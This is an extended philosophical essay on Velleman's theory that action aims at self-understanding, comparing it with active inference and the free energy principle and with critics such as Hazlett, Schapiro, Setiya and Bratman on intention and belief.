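Hohwy calls the brain *self-evidencing*, adapting a term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow. The hypothesis that somebody walked past explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for that hypothesis. This is circular but harmless. In the same way, a brain that successfully explains its sensory signals gains evidence for the model it used. By acting, it can also produce signals that fit the model. Friston told The Montreal Review, in *If I Exist I Have Adapted*, that a creature embodying such a model is in effect "seeking evidence for my own existence".

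The woman who says "I'm leaving" and then leaves is in a similar position. Her intention helps explain why she left, and her leaving confirms what she expected. Unlike the footprint, though, the confirming event happens partly because she expected it. Here is how the two accounts of a movement compare:

| | Active inference | Velleman |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the expectation | The sensations of a completed movement | An action, described so as to explain it |
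| What moves the body | Reflexes that cancel the prediction error | Existing motives, with support from the drive toward self-understanding |
| Why the expectation survives | It has high precision | The person can make it true by acting |
| Result of a failure | Prediction error | The person no longer understands what she is doing |

The accounts are most alike in treating an expectation as a cause of its own truth, but they time the expectation differently. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the brain predicts the signals it would be receiving *now* if the movement had already happened. That prediction is false when the brain makes it. Velleman's agent expects that she will move, and her expectation is true if she does. Fisher and Hohwy (2024) accept in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* that planning and deciding are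 in a generic sense "wishful" on the predictive theory. Velleman's theory requires people to form a belief before they have enough evidence for it, but not to believe anything false.

The false prediction also causes a practical problem, because a speaker has to keep track of where her tongue is while she moves it somewhere else. *Active inference and speech motor control* points out that a single prediction cannot do both jobs, since it must give way to sensory feedback to track the tongue and resist that feedback to move it. Yet people do monitor and correct their movements as they make them. On Velleman's account, you can believe that you are going to put out your hand while seeing that it is still at your side.

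### Why not sit in a dark room?

If the brain only tries to avoid surprisal, people should apparently shut themselves in dark, silent rooms, where their predictions of darkness would always be right. Lundh quotes a recent version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise.

Friston and his colleagues reply that surprisal depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an agent's states are overall from how surprising they are given what the agent expects. Some of these expectations may be innate, such as not running low on blood sugar or water, so being locked in a dark room would be very surprising for most agents. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that it might be normal for a bat, and some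 animals have evolved to live in caves.

Junker and colleagues call the built-in expectations "optimistic priors". A prior is a probability assigned before the evidence comes in. A person in the dark room keeps predicting a full stomach. As she gets hungry, her prediction error grows, and the only way to get rid of it is to leave and eat.

The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that this reply makes it very hard to explain how people change what they want. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, complains that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals." Junker and colleagues report a later version of his argument, in which someone drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction has to resist evidence, because otherwise a long thirsty walk might persuade her that it is false. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to drop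 the prediction at once. Her brain could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for every other situation in which she ought not to drink. If her desires were separate from her predictions, she could simply come to prefer bottled drinks without changing her other beliefs.

A second reply uses *expected* free energy, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015. The agent scores several courses of action by how much uncertainty each would remove and how close each would bring it to its "preferred outcomes". On this account, someone entering a dark room would turn on the light because that removes uncertainty about what is in it.

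Junker and colleagues argue that preferred outcomes are really desires. The standard models store beliefs about the environment in two tables of numbers and preferred outcomes in a third. If an agent prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue, it learns to expect blue, but the third table doesn't change, so the agent still wants red. Friston and his colleagues define a preferred outcome as one that the agent expects, before any evidence, to bring about. But unlike the agent's other expectations, this one need not change in response to what the agent observes.

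Other theorists have tried to reconcile predictions with desires. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that certain predictions, which they call "first priors", take priority over the rest and play the role of desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues for two kinds of state, one for what is probable and one for what is valuable to the agent. The second view is easier to defend. If a state guides action and persists when the agent learns that the world doesn't match it, it is still like a desire even if we call it a prediction.

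Velleman never needed to get rid of desires, so the dark room is much less of a problem for him. Hunger gets a person out of the room, and the drive toward self-understanding favors eating because her hunger explains it. Someone with only this drive would not look for a dark room, since she would have no motive for going there. But a drive strong enough to reshape a person's other motives might still lead her to simplify her life.

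Preferred outcomes correspond fairly well to Velleman's first-order motives. A counterpart to the second-order drive is harder to find. The best candidate is the part of expected free energy that rewards reducing uncertainty, since Velleman thinks the drive comes from curiosity. But this part often favours trying something new, whereas Velleman's drive favours doing what a person can already explain.

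### Foreseeing without understanding

Velleman's agents want to be able to explain what they do as well as foresee it, and a person can foresee something without being able to explain it. For example, a man whose eyelid twitches every evening at nine soon learns to predict the twitch, but he may still have no idea why it happens.

Hohwy could reply that prediction, as he understands it, already involves explanation. The brain predicts its signals by modelling their causes, and he describes this process as a form of inference to the best explanation. This reply works for footprints and apples, but self-understanding requires representing the person's own motives and traits as causes. A brain might predict every sensation of a walk to the shops from the layout of the streets and the rhythm of the legs, without representing why the person wanted to go.

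Junker and colleagues discuss simulations in which agents learned what they preferred from what they had most often observed. An agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to prefer the obstacles. They compare this with a visitor to an Italian village with only one restaurant, who orders at random and keeps a tally of what he eats. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so he starts to favour it, which raises its tally further. Eventually he concludes that he is someone who enjoys spaghetti, and he happily eats it for the rest of his life.

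This sounds like a parody of Velleman. The visitor forms a conception of himself from what he has done and then acts to match it, as the woman in the bar did when she came to think of herself as someone who always stays. But Velleman can object that the visitor started ordering spaghetti by chance, so the tally lets him predict his order but doesn't explain it. If he doesn't particularly like spaghetti, he ought to wonder why he keeps ordering it, and on Velleman's view that puzzlement should tend to stop him.

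A drive to predict oneself would therefore strengthen a pointless habit, while a drive to understand oneself should weaken it. Experimenters could try to distinguish the two drives by getting people into a habit they can foresee but not explain and seeing whether it lasts. This would be difficult because people readily invent explanations. The visitor, for example, might tell himself that he is a creature of habit, which would make his dinners intelligible again.

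### Bacteria, sweat and reflexes

In the interview *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, Friston says that "any entity with persistent characteristics can be described as self-evidencing". This follows from the free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps its organisation over time will reduce free energy, or at least appear to. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston apply active inference to bacteria, and Junker and colleagues mention rocks and oil drops. Velleman wanted an aim that would distinguish agents from everything else, which an aim shared with bacteria cannot do.

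The principle also doesn't distinguish a person's actions from the rest of what her body does. Parr and his co-authors, as Lundh quotes them, treat sweating, buying a drink and installing air conditioning as ways of controlling the same thing at different levels. Velleman denied that the aim of action belongs to the kind of system that makes palms sweat. He also distinguished catching a glass automatically from catching it deliberately, but if all bodily movement comes from reflexes fulfilling predictions, then reflexes carry out both catches.

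A defender of active inference could answer that creatures differ in their models. A bacterium's model may cover little more than nutrients, while a person's model includes herself, her motives and the different things she might do next. We could then define an agent as something that predicts its own behaviour using a conception of itself. This sensible proposal is close to Velleman's. But the self-conception then distinguishes agents from other things, and the free energy principle adds nothing to that distinction. Lundh also doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely to happen.

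Another difficulty is that hardly anyone wants to minimise free energy, even if their brain does so. This need not rule out a connection between the two drives, because people get hungry without knowing anything about the processes in the gut and brain that make them hungry. Velleman himself thinks that people stay consistent with themselves mostly unconsciously. Active inference might therefore describe how a brain implements a drive toward self-understanding, but a brain could implement ordinary beliefs and desires in the same way. Junker and colleagues think that the version of active inference with preferred outcomes is compatible with standard theories of action, so its success would not favour Velleman over Davidson.

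The predictive theory could have given Velleman more specific support through its account of intentions. Junker and colleagues consider two things in the theory that an intention might be. It might be the course of action that the agent has selected, which would seem to reduce it to the beliefs and preferences behind the selection. Or, as Friston and colleagues have suggested, it might be a prior belief that one will bring about a certain state. The second idea is very close to Velleman's view of intention as a self-fulfilling belief, but Junker and colleagues doubt that such beliefs differ enough from other beliefs and desires to play the special part in planning that philosophers like Bratman give to intentions.

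Another question is how the brain decides which predictions get high precision. If the person adjusts the precision of her predictions as she sees fit, the theory has explained her agency by assuming an agent inside her. Much the same worry led Velleman to look for a motive that could play the agent's role. Deliberation adds to the problem, since *The Problem of Mental Action* questions whether predictive processing can explain mental actions such as building an argument, for which there may be no bodily sensations to predict.

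If someone is choosing between two equally good holidays, and the predictions favouring each have exactly the same precision, nothing in the simpler version of the theory breaks the tie. One could say that some deeper expectation always makes a difference, but then nobody ever faces a choice between equally good options. Velleman can say that either prediction would come true, but he is hardly better able to explain how the traveller settles on one.

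### Building a self out of predictions

Several theorists have used these ideas to explain what a self is. Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013), in *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, connect them with the most basic experience of being a self, which people have before they reflect on themselves and which depends on the brain's modelling of its own body. Safron (2021), in *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, gives models of the body a larger role. He describes them as body maps that both predict and control, and suggests that they help explain purposeful behaviour without assuming a little person inside the head.

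These selves include too little for Velleman's purposes. A model of her body lets a woman recognize that the arm reaching for the glass is hers, but not that she is tired, hates being late and thinks of herself as someone who leaves on time. A predictive theorist could try to account for this further self-knowledge with Hohwy's claim that higher levels of the brain track slower regularities. A person's character and the story she tells about her life both change slowly, so both might belong near the top of the hierarchy. The theory could then include a narrative self, but this would not show that people act in order to keep the narrative coherent.

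Hohwy comes closer to Velleman in his book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (MIT Press, 2026). He describes an agent who uses a model of the world and of herself to explain what she observes in both. These observations become evidence for her model, so the more she explains, the more she self-evidences. If she explains her behaviour by her own motives, she is doing what Velleman thinks every agent does. But Velleman starts from a difference between two ways of catching a glass, whereas Hohwy bases his account on a claim about what it is to exist.

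They also disagree about other people. In the first chapter of *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy writes of the mind's "profound epistemic solitude", since it has to work everything out from behind the sensory organs. In *How We Get Along*, by contrast, people develop shared ways of making sense to each other. Active inference can accommodate some coordination. Parr and his co-authors describe two birds that expect to hear the same song, so when one stops, the other takes over to remove the prediction error. The birds take turns, but neither needs to find the other intelligible.

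### Has the principle any testable content?

The free energy principle can be read in two ways, and Junker and colleagues think much depends on which one is right. On the first reading, living things survive *by means of* mechanisms that minimise free energy, and scientists could look for those mechanisms. On the second, anyone can describe a lasting system *as if* it minimised free energy, regardless of what happens inside it. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) states the core idea in the second way.

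Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about whether active inference can be falsified. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the criticism that its predictions are too similar to those of other theories for it to be falsifiable, and Friston's reply that the free energy principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability is not a clear goal for it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the principle alone can't be claimed as a discovery about brains.

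*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), a study of small artificial networks, adds that surprisal can equal minimised free energy even if the physical system performs no inference. In the sleeper example, the two quantities were equal once her brain had found the right estimate, but a theorist could write the same equality for a system that never estimated anything. The paper leaves open the wider disputes about whether the principle rests on sound assumptions and whether it applies one explanation to too many phenomena.

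Philosophers disagree about whether the principle can show what sort of beings we are. ISPSM (2026), an international society for the philosophy of the sciences of the mind, announced a symposium in May on Hohwy's book and Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive*. Hohwy thinks the principle can show this, but Nave disagrees, drawing on the enactivist tradition, whose proponents understand minds through the activity of living bodies.

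The "as if" reading cannot support Velleman's view. If every lasting system can be described as reducing free energy, the description would fit people equally well whether or not they wanted to understand themselves. The claim that the signals moving our muscles are predictions and not commands is more specific, and it could turn out to be false. If it is true, at least one kind of expectation can move a hand. This matters to Velleman because it would make it less mysterious how believing that you will catch the glass could help you catch it, even though the belief and the neural prediction are different things.

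## Does every action aim at self-understanding?

People who move their hands on purpose do not usually seem to be trying to understand themselves, even if an expectation can move a hand. Hazlett describes being hungry, unwrapping a bagel with cream cheese and bacon, and taking a bite. His eating makes psychological sense, but he isn't *trying* to do something that makes sense. He wants the bagel and knows how to eat it. He says that adding a motive of being intelligible would posit "one thought too many".

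Other critics also complain, in different ways, that Velleman has described an unusually reflective way of acting and mistaken it for acting in general. Velleman doesn't believe that the man with the bagel has to think about himself. But his replies vary from case to case, and some weaken the claim that *every* action aims at self-understanding.

### Dogs and toddlers

A dog that fetches its lead because it wants a walk seems to act, and so does a two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits. Yet the dog has no self-conception to live up to, and the child has at most the beginnings of one. Majors (2007), reviewing Kieran Setiya's *Reasons without Rationalism*, complained that action theory as a whole neglects how intentional action grows out of our animal nature, both in evolution and in a child's development.

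Children are the easier case for Velleman. The youngest in the marble experiment may not have understood lasting traits, but a child doesn't need the idea of a trait to explain what she is doing. She can just say "I'm hungry." A child who can say why she wants the chair has more or less what the theory requires, which infants and animals lack.

Velleman handles them with his answer to Mele, that behaviour counts as action if it is close enough to the paradigm cases. How close it has to be depends partly on what is at stake. We might say the dog broke the vase when deciding where to keep vases, but hesitate to call the breakage the dog's doing when somebody wants to punish the dog.

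Velleman admitted that he had never gone beyond the paradigm cases, and suspected a deeper disagreement with Mele. He thought Mele uses words like "choice" and "action" as names for whatever goes on in a certain part of human life, whereas he himself thinks they are descriptions, which might turn out to fit nothing. If they are names, we should study dull samples as well as impressive ones, as a zoologist studying what birds are looks at hens as well as eagles. Velleman's focus on paradigm cases is at least common. Ferrero, in *Action*, also concentrates on full-blooded cases, and compares purposive behaviour of which people are barely aware to the lesser agency of other animals.

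The dog, though, has no drive toward self-understanding, not even a weak one, so it is hard to see how its behaviour resembles the paradigm. Its behaviour is like ours in having a goal, adjusting to obstacles and stopping when the dog loses interest. If those similarities are enough to make fetching the lead a marginal case of action, the drive seems to be something extra that human beings have rather than what makes behaviour action.

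The answer to Mele also fits badly with Velleman's later claim, in *Symposium on How We Get Along* (2014), that aiming at intelligibility is necessary for acting. In 2004 he denied that philosophers can state necessary and sufficient conditions for action. He can hold both views only if "action" in the later essay means full-blooded action. In that case, the scope of the thesis depends on how much of what adults do is full-blooded.

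### Whims, habits and skill

A man runs his hand along some railings as he walks past and, when asked why, says "No reason." In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin (2023) suspects that acting for no reason differs from acting for no *particular* reason, and mentions someone who smashes a plate. Kirwin also describes someone who makes a cutting remark precisely because it will hurt.

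The plate and the remark are bigger problems for the view that people always see some good in what they do than for Velleman. Anger explains smashing the plate and spite explains the remark, so both actions can make sense to people who see nothing good in them. The railings are a harder case for Velleman, because only a passing urge explains what the man does. Velleman accepts that people can act out of a motive without acting for a reason, so he could treat this as mere activity. Or he could say that the man knows he felt like doing it and wants no further understanding of something so trivial.

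Habits are much more common than whims. In the doctoral thesis *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) attacks the category of mere activity, which Velleman shares with Frankfurt. Their examples include drumming your fingers on the table and scratching your head while absorbed in a book. These supposedly fall short of action because they lack conscious attention and control, but Ally objects that much skilled performance lacks them too. A driver changes gear while listening to the radio, and a violinist may need to concentrate only at the start of a difficult movement, yet nobody denies that driving and playing the violin are actions. Following William James, Ally adds that habits save mental effort and that people would have to abandon many of their goals without them.

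This shows that attention doesn't separate action from mere activity. But Velleman's test is whether the person regulates what she does, and the driver passes it more easily than the reader. She changes gear as part of driving home, which she knows she is doing and could explain. The reader's scratching isn't part of anything he set out to do. Still, he would stop if you asked him to, and he could tell you that his head itched, so it isn't obvious that the difference between him and the driver should matter so much.

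Suppose the driver sets out for a friend's house on a Saturday and out of habit takes the road to her office. When she notices, she wonders what she is doing and turns round, as Velleman would expect. But by then she has been driving competently for ten minutes, and he holds that people don't do anything until they know they are going to do it. His best answer is that she thought she knew. She expected to drive to her friend's house and believed she was doing so, so nothing frustrated her drive toward self-understanding until she noticed the road.

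Slips of the tongue are a similar case. Velleman follows Freud in attributing them to desires that the speaker didn't mean to express. Ally's example is George H. W. Bush, who said in a 1988 speech that "we've had some sex" when he meant "setbacks". Ally compares this with pressing the cappuccino button on a drinks machine when you want a decaf. Nobody would attribute that mistake to a hidden desire for cappuccino. You pressed a button intentionally, although you didn't intend to press that one. Ally's description is simpler than Velleman's and doesn't require a third category between actions and things that merely happen to people.

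Ally does admit some borderline cases, and one of them supports Velleman. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove 14 miles to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and nearly killed her father. A year later a court cleared him because he had been sleepwalking. He steered the car, but we hesitate to say that *he* did any of it, as Velleman's theory predicts if Parks had no understanding of what he was doing. But the case doesn't show that self-understanding was the crucial thing missing, because in sleepwalkers the parts of the brain responsible for judgement and planning also behave as if they were in deep sleep.

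At the other extreme, some people are so skilled and absorbed that they forget themselves. *Control, Self, and Consciousness* discusses flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for fluid, completely immersed performance. Flow challenges the idea that control depends on self-consciousness. But it occurs only when an activity has clear goals and gives quick feedback, and the performer must know what to do. A climber in flow may not think about herself for an hour, yet she knows that she is reaching for the next hold and why. Velleman's theory requires only this knowledge. In *How We Get Along*, he quotes a philosopher whose thoughts follow a psychological order instead of a logical one, and claims that the writer made sense to himself without attending to his own psychology. The passage may well make sense in that way, but this alone doesn't show that a wish to make sense produced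 it.

Ally also questions whether people know what they are doing without observing themselves, which Velleman set out to explain. James described patients with no feeling in one arm. If you hold such a patient's arm still and tell him to raise it with his eyes closed, he is astonished when he opens them and finds that it hasn't moved. Ally concludes that people know *why* they are acting without having to look, but not always *what* their bodies are doing. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Velleman's theory. He never said that expectations about one's own movements always come true, and Ally accepts that people know why they are acting, which matters more to the theory.

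### Acting out of character

In a 2013 paper in *Philosophical Explorations*, Clea Rees argues that someone may deliberately do something that doesn't make sense given her own conception of herself or anyone else's conception of her. For example, a reserved man who hates being looked at might decide, without being pushed, to stand up and sing at a wedding, even though neither he nor his friends can reconcile this with the sort of person he is.

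Velleman can allow for failure because, as Katsafanas points out, an action has to *aim* at the standard but doesn't have to meet it, just as a bad chess player is still playing chess. But the singer knowingly acts out of character, rather than trying to act in character and failing.

One reply is that the man's fondness for the bride outweighed his drive toward self-understanding, which in this case was a wish to be recognisably himself. But behaviour is supposed to become action because the drive guides it, and here the drive inclined him against singing. Velleman would have to say that it still played a smaller part, by making sure that the man at least knew he was about to sing.

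Velleman also uses "in character" more broadly than most people do, to cover passing attitudes as well as lasting traits. If the singer felt a rush of affection for the couple, singing was in character for him at that moment. This accounts for most ordinary examples, perhaps including any that Rees could offer. Unfortunately, it also makes acting in character very easy, because anyone who acts on a motive has at least one attitude that fits what he does, the motive itself.

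Schapiro (2014) had trouble with the same notion in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*. Acting in character can't just mean acting on motives you correctly believe you have, because Velleman approves of people who make themselves brave by believing, falsely at first, that they are brave. It also can't mean living up to an ideal, because he thinks that doing so is sometimes inauthentic. Velleman answered that the belief that you are brave fails if you don't go on to act bravely, which is a clear test but one that nobody can apply until afterwards.

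Katsafanas accepts that Velleman gives good arguments that agents want *some* knowledge of what they are doing. But Velleman also claims that people have more reason to do what they would understand better, which is true only if they want as much self-knowledge as possible. The underlying problem, Katsafanas argues, is that nothing Velleman says shows that people have this stronger desire. People can want to know about quantum physics and be satisfied with a popular book, and someone might likewise be content with "the merest scrap" of knowledge about himself.

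The singer is a counterexample to the stronger claim but not the weaker one. He knows that he is singing and has a rough idea why, but he would have understood himself better if he had stayed in his seat. Velleman therefore can't use the weaker claim to answer Rees and the stronger one to explain choices. The woman deciding whether to stay for another drink would know well enough what she was doing either way, so only a desire for *more* understanding could favour going home.

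Velleman's best defence is that people have a general appetite for understanding, and that people normally want more of what they have an appetite for. This is plausible as a tendency. But, as Hazlett notes, it has the awkward consequence that spontaneous, inexplicable actions tend to be bad *as actions*, which most of the wedding guests would probably deny.

### Thinking of the child

A woman sees a child fall into a canal and jumps in. She is thinking about the child, not about what would make sense for someone like her. If she were also trying to make sense of herself, her motive would seem less admirable.

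Schapiro thinks Velleman's comparison with theatre invites this worry. She argues that people watching bad acting usually understand what is going on, but are bored and disappointed because they can't lose themselves in the play. If agents are an audience to themselves in that sense, what matters to the woman at the canal is whether her rescue makes a satisfying performance. Schapiro doesn't believe Velleman means this, but she says the comparison can make human agency look unattractively self-absorbed.

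Velleman agreed that agents don't want to suspend disbelief about themselves, since doing so would only encourage self-deception. He maintained that audiences do care about understanding, because a character whose behaviour made no sense would not be believable. He replied to the charge of self-absorption that the drive for self-understanding works mostly unconsciously, so people don't have to attend to themselves.

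The drive is also only a second-order motive. The woman jumps in because she cares about the child, and the drive reinforces this concern, so the theory doesn't imply that she is secretly acting for her own sake. It does imply, unattractively but perhaps correctly, that the drive would have held her back if jumping in had made no sense to her. For example, a man convinced that he is a coward might stand on the towpath longer than he would have with no opinion of himself.

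A bigger difficulty arises if the woman was in the water before she had time to think. Her leap then resembles the reflex of catching a falling glass, which Velleman denied was an action, yet most people would call the rescue hers and admire her for it. Velleman could point out that people count more things as someone's doing when a lot is at stake. But then the rescue counts as her action because of other people's interest in it rather than her own understanding of it. Or he could say that the drive toward self-understanding worked too fast for her to notice, but he would then need to explain why it doesn't work just as fast in the reflex.

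Schapiro gives a more everyday example, in which she sits down to grade a stack of papers and finds an hour later that she has browsed the web, answered email and shopped online. She might well say "I don't know what I've been doing!", which she wouldn't say if she had finished the grading, even if finishing had surprised her. Velleman was delighted with the example and said he had precisely this kind of clear-sightedness in mind.

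He should perhaps have been more cautious. Schapiro chose what to buy, and answering her email presumably meant composing sentences. If none of this was full-blooded action, much of what people do at work isn't either. If it was, people can act without the clear-sightedness that he says is at stake in every action. Schapiro also suggests a different explanation, that different parts of her were not communicating properly. She might easily have predicted that she would waste the hour, so the problem wasn't that she surprised herself. On this view, which she associates with Plato, people value self-understanding because they want to be undivided, so the desire for self-understanding is not basic.

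### Can beliefs do the work without the drive?

Setiya agrees with much of what Velleman says about acting for a reason. In *Explaining Action* (2003), he argued that someone who acts for a reason takes it to explain what she is doing, but needn't take it to justify her action. If you go for a walk because the weather is fine, you believe that this is why you are walking. His 2007 book calls this a "desire-like belief", which both represents you as walking for that reason and moves you to do so.

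If a belief can do this by itself, the desire Velleman adds is unnecessary. According to *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* (Silverstein 2010), this is Setiya's main objection. Dropping the desire would also answer the complaint about the bagel, since Hazlett's belief that he is eating because he is hungry would help to move him even if he didn't want to understand himself.

Silverstein defends Velleman's explanation of why some beliefs about ourselves move us to act when most don't. Setiya says that the ones that do are a special kind of state, namely intentions, but Silverstein replies that calling them intentions doesn't explain why they move us. Velleman's explanation is that we want to understand what we do, and these beliefs tell us what we would understand doing. Silverstein adds that Velleman's theory addresses other puzzles, such as why the future seems open when we deliberate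 and how several people can share one intention. Setiya's account describes what is going on while someone acts, but not how people reason beforehand, when there is no action yet for a reason to explain.

The point about why beliefs move people is the most persuasive. Setiya could ask why the desire to understand moves anyone, but every theory has to take something as given, and nearly everyone accepts that desires move people. The other puzzles support Velleman's theory only if it solves them better than the alternatives do, and Bratman, for example, explains shared intentions in terms of plans.

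Setiya and Velleman might also make different predictions. For Setiya, an intention moves you because it is an intention. For Velleman, it should move you less if you can't see why you would do such a thing. Experimenters could ask people to resolve to tap a blue door on their way out, and give only some of them an explanation of why people like them might want to. If the others tapped the door just as often, the desire to understand would seem unnecessary for an intention to move someone. But it would be hard to find an explanation that didn't also make people more eager to tap the door.

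### What would count against the thesis?

The replies about unconscious, second-order motives protect Velleman from the charge of intellectualism. Hazlett's failure to notice a wish to be intelligible is weak evidence that he lacks one, since people overlook many influences on what they do. But these replies mean that Velleman can't support his view by appealing to how acting feels. Restricting the view to paradigm cases is a bigger concession, because he then no longer claims that every action aims at self-understanding.

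Together, the replies could make the thesis impossible to refute. If someone shows no sign of wanting to make sense, the drive may be unconscious. If he plainly defies his own self-conception, some passing attitude may make his behaviour intelligible. If there is no such attitude, Velleman can call what he did mere activity. Each answer is reasonable in some cases, but a critic has to know in advance which one applies.

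Hazlett considers a different fallback position, on which intelligibility is a standard of correctness for actions whether or not agents care about it. No experiment could refute this, but the view would lose Velleman's mechanism, because a standard that people don't care about can't get them to do what they expect to do. Velleman says that concern for intelligibility is "naturally inescapable", which is a claim about people that could be false.

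To test the claim that every full-blooded action aims at self-understanding, we would have to identify such actions without first asking whether the drive for self-understanding was at work. The example of the good cry suggests three criteria: the person knows what she is doing, can stop, and could have committed herself to it in advance. We can't use acting for a reason as a criterion, because Velleman defines reasons in terms of self-understanding. If the claim is true, behaviour that meets the three criteria should be sensitive to whether the agent can explain it.

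Katsafanas gives the example of wanting some coffee. If he walked to the kitchen and poured himself a cup, he would know what he was doing, but if he poured the whole pot down the sink, he wouldn't. To adapt the example, suppose that people often did things like this. They announced beforehand that they would pour the coffee away and could have stopped at any time, but they had no idea why they were doing it and were neither puzzled nor hesitant. Velleman would then be wrong about what distinguishes action. Most of us would find such a person bizarre, which is some evidence in Velleman's favour.

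Brain damage might provide a stricter test. Ally cites the philosopher Joëlle Proust on patients with frontal lobe injuries, who can still move, think and want things but often fail to start doing what they judge desirable. If some of them also expected to act and still wanted to understand themselves, the expectation and the desire together would not be enough to produce action. It would be worse for Velleman if other patients lost all interest in understanding themselves but still weighed options, made plans and kept to them.

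## Does the view turn deciding what to do into predicting what one will do?

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler use an example to show that people usually settle what they *will* do by deciding what *to* do. Daniel is invited to a wedding, and a friend asks whether he will be there. He could consult the evidence, such as how many weddings he has skipped before, but normally he would think about whether he would enjoy it, what the journey would cost and whether he owes it to the couple, and then say "I'll be there."

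On Velleman's view, we should expect this. Bratman (1999), in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, traces the view to the claims that practical reasoning, which concerns what to do, is a kind of theoretical reasoning, which concerns what is true, and that intentions, the conclusions of practical reasoning, are beliefs. If both claims are right, Daniel seems to be doing much the same thing his friend would do if she guessed whether he was coming, and we may wonder whether he is still making a decision.

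The idea that intending is linked to believing is older than Velleman's theory. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of a book by Bratman, Millgram recalls an observation by Gilbert Harman. If a man says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery, he is joking, since people who intend to do something more or less think they will do it. Harman thought this distinguished intending from hoping and wishing. He claimed only that intending *involves* believing, whereas Velleman originally defined an intention as a kind of belief.

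### What a plan requires

Harman and Velleman were both attracted to the link between intention and belief because it would explain why plans have to be consistent with each other and why a plan to reach some end has to include the means. If intentions are beliefs, these demands might be the ones that apply to beliefs in general.

Suppose Daniel intends to go to the wedding and can get there only by a train on which he has to book a seat. Following a version of the argument by Kieran Setiya, which Levy, in *Why Cognitivism?*, sets out, we can write his beliefs like this:

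1. I will be at the wedding. (This is his intention to go.)
2. I won't be there unless I book a seat, and I won't book one unless I now intend to.
3. So I will book a seat, because I now intend to. (This is his intention to book.)

If Daniel accepts the first two lines but not the third, he fails to draw a conclusion that follows from his beliefs. If he also believes that he won't book a seat, he contradicts himself. The second half of line 2 matters because people don't have to intend everything their plans depend on. Daniel won't reach the wedding unless his heart keeps beating, but he doesn't have to plan for that.

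Consistency doesn't require Daniel to book the seat, because he could also restore it by giving up the wedding. A demand for consistency creates no reason to take the means, which is an advantage over theories on which intending an end directly gives someone such a reason. White (2020) explains in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that those theories face a "bootstrapping" objection, because they imply that a person could give himself a reason to do something foolish just by intending an end that required it.

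The derivation covers only some plans, though. Millgram points out that people rarely have exactly one way to get something done. In his example, some people need to kill time until a demonstration ends and the buses are running again. Sitting in a pizza place would kill time, so they sit there, unless the pizza is bad or the music is annoying. This is a poor inference from one belief to another, because "we will kill some time" and "sitting here would kill time" don't imply "we will sit here."

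Consistency of belief can require people to fill in their plans, but it seldom determines how. Velleman and Harman can offer more guidance, because they think theoretical reasoning includes looking for explanations as well as avoiding contradictions. But a wish to kill time would explain sitting in a pizza place and browsing in a bookshop equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something else.

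### Being wrong about what one intends

Bratman objects that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose Daniel looked up the trains last week and now wrongly remembers deciding to book a seat. He believes that he will be at the wedding, that he needs a seat, and that he will book one because he intends to. His beliefs fit together, but he doesn't intend to book a seat, so his plan is missing a step. Millgram reports Bratman's conclusion that such people are not fully rational despite having consistent beliefs, which would mean that the demand on plans is more than a demand on beliefs.

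Bratman needs only the point that Daniel's plan has a gap that his beliefs do not have, so his argument does not depend on calling Daniel irrational rather than forgetful.

Setiya's wording suggests a reply, at least for those who identify intentions with beliefs. Line 3 is the claim that Daniel will book a seat *because he now intends to*. If an intention is a belief that one will do something because of that very belief, someone who believes line 3 is close to having the intention already. Harman cannot give this reply, since on his view a person could have the belief without the intention.

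The reply does not quite succeed. Daniel's belief refers to a decision he thinks he made last week. He thinks "I've decided to book", which is different from "I'm hereby booking". Velleman could add that the mistake will tend to correct itself, because expecting to book a seat should make Daniel more likely to book one. That is plausible, since people who wrongly think they have agreed to go to a party often end up going. But it would mean, oddly, that someone could acquire an intention by misremembering.

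### Forgetful cyclists and free throws

Some people seem to intend things they doubt they will do. The usual reply is that they intend only to *try*, as with the runner who would love to finish a marathon. This reply is harder to apply to Bratman's best-known example, in which a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that once he starts pedalling he is likely to go on autopilot and ride past. Levy, following Holton, observes that nobody is guarding the shop, so it is strange to say that the cyclist intends to "try" to stop. And if he forgets to stop, he will also forget to try, so he has the same reason to doubt that he will try.

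Marušić and Schwenkler reply that such intentions are partial, and that the beliefs are partial in the same way. Petra intends to fly to Paris in February but fears that the airline's workers will strike. What she really intends is to fly if there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly if there is no strike. Borrowing from the philosopher Luca Ferrero, they write the structure of an intention to do φ as

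[PRE *P*₁, *P*₂, …] (φ IF *C*₁, *C*₂, …).

The *P*s are conditions that must hold for Petra to be able to fly, such as there being no strike. The *C*s are conditions without which she would choose not to fly, such as not having flu. Her behaviour supports the analysis, because while she is worried about a strike she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel.

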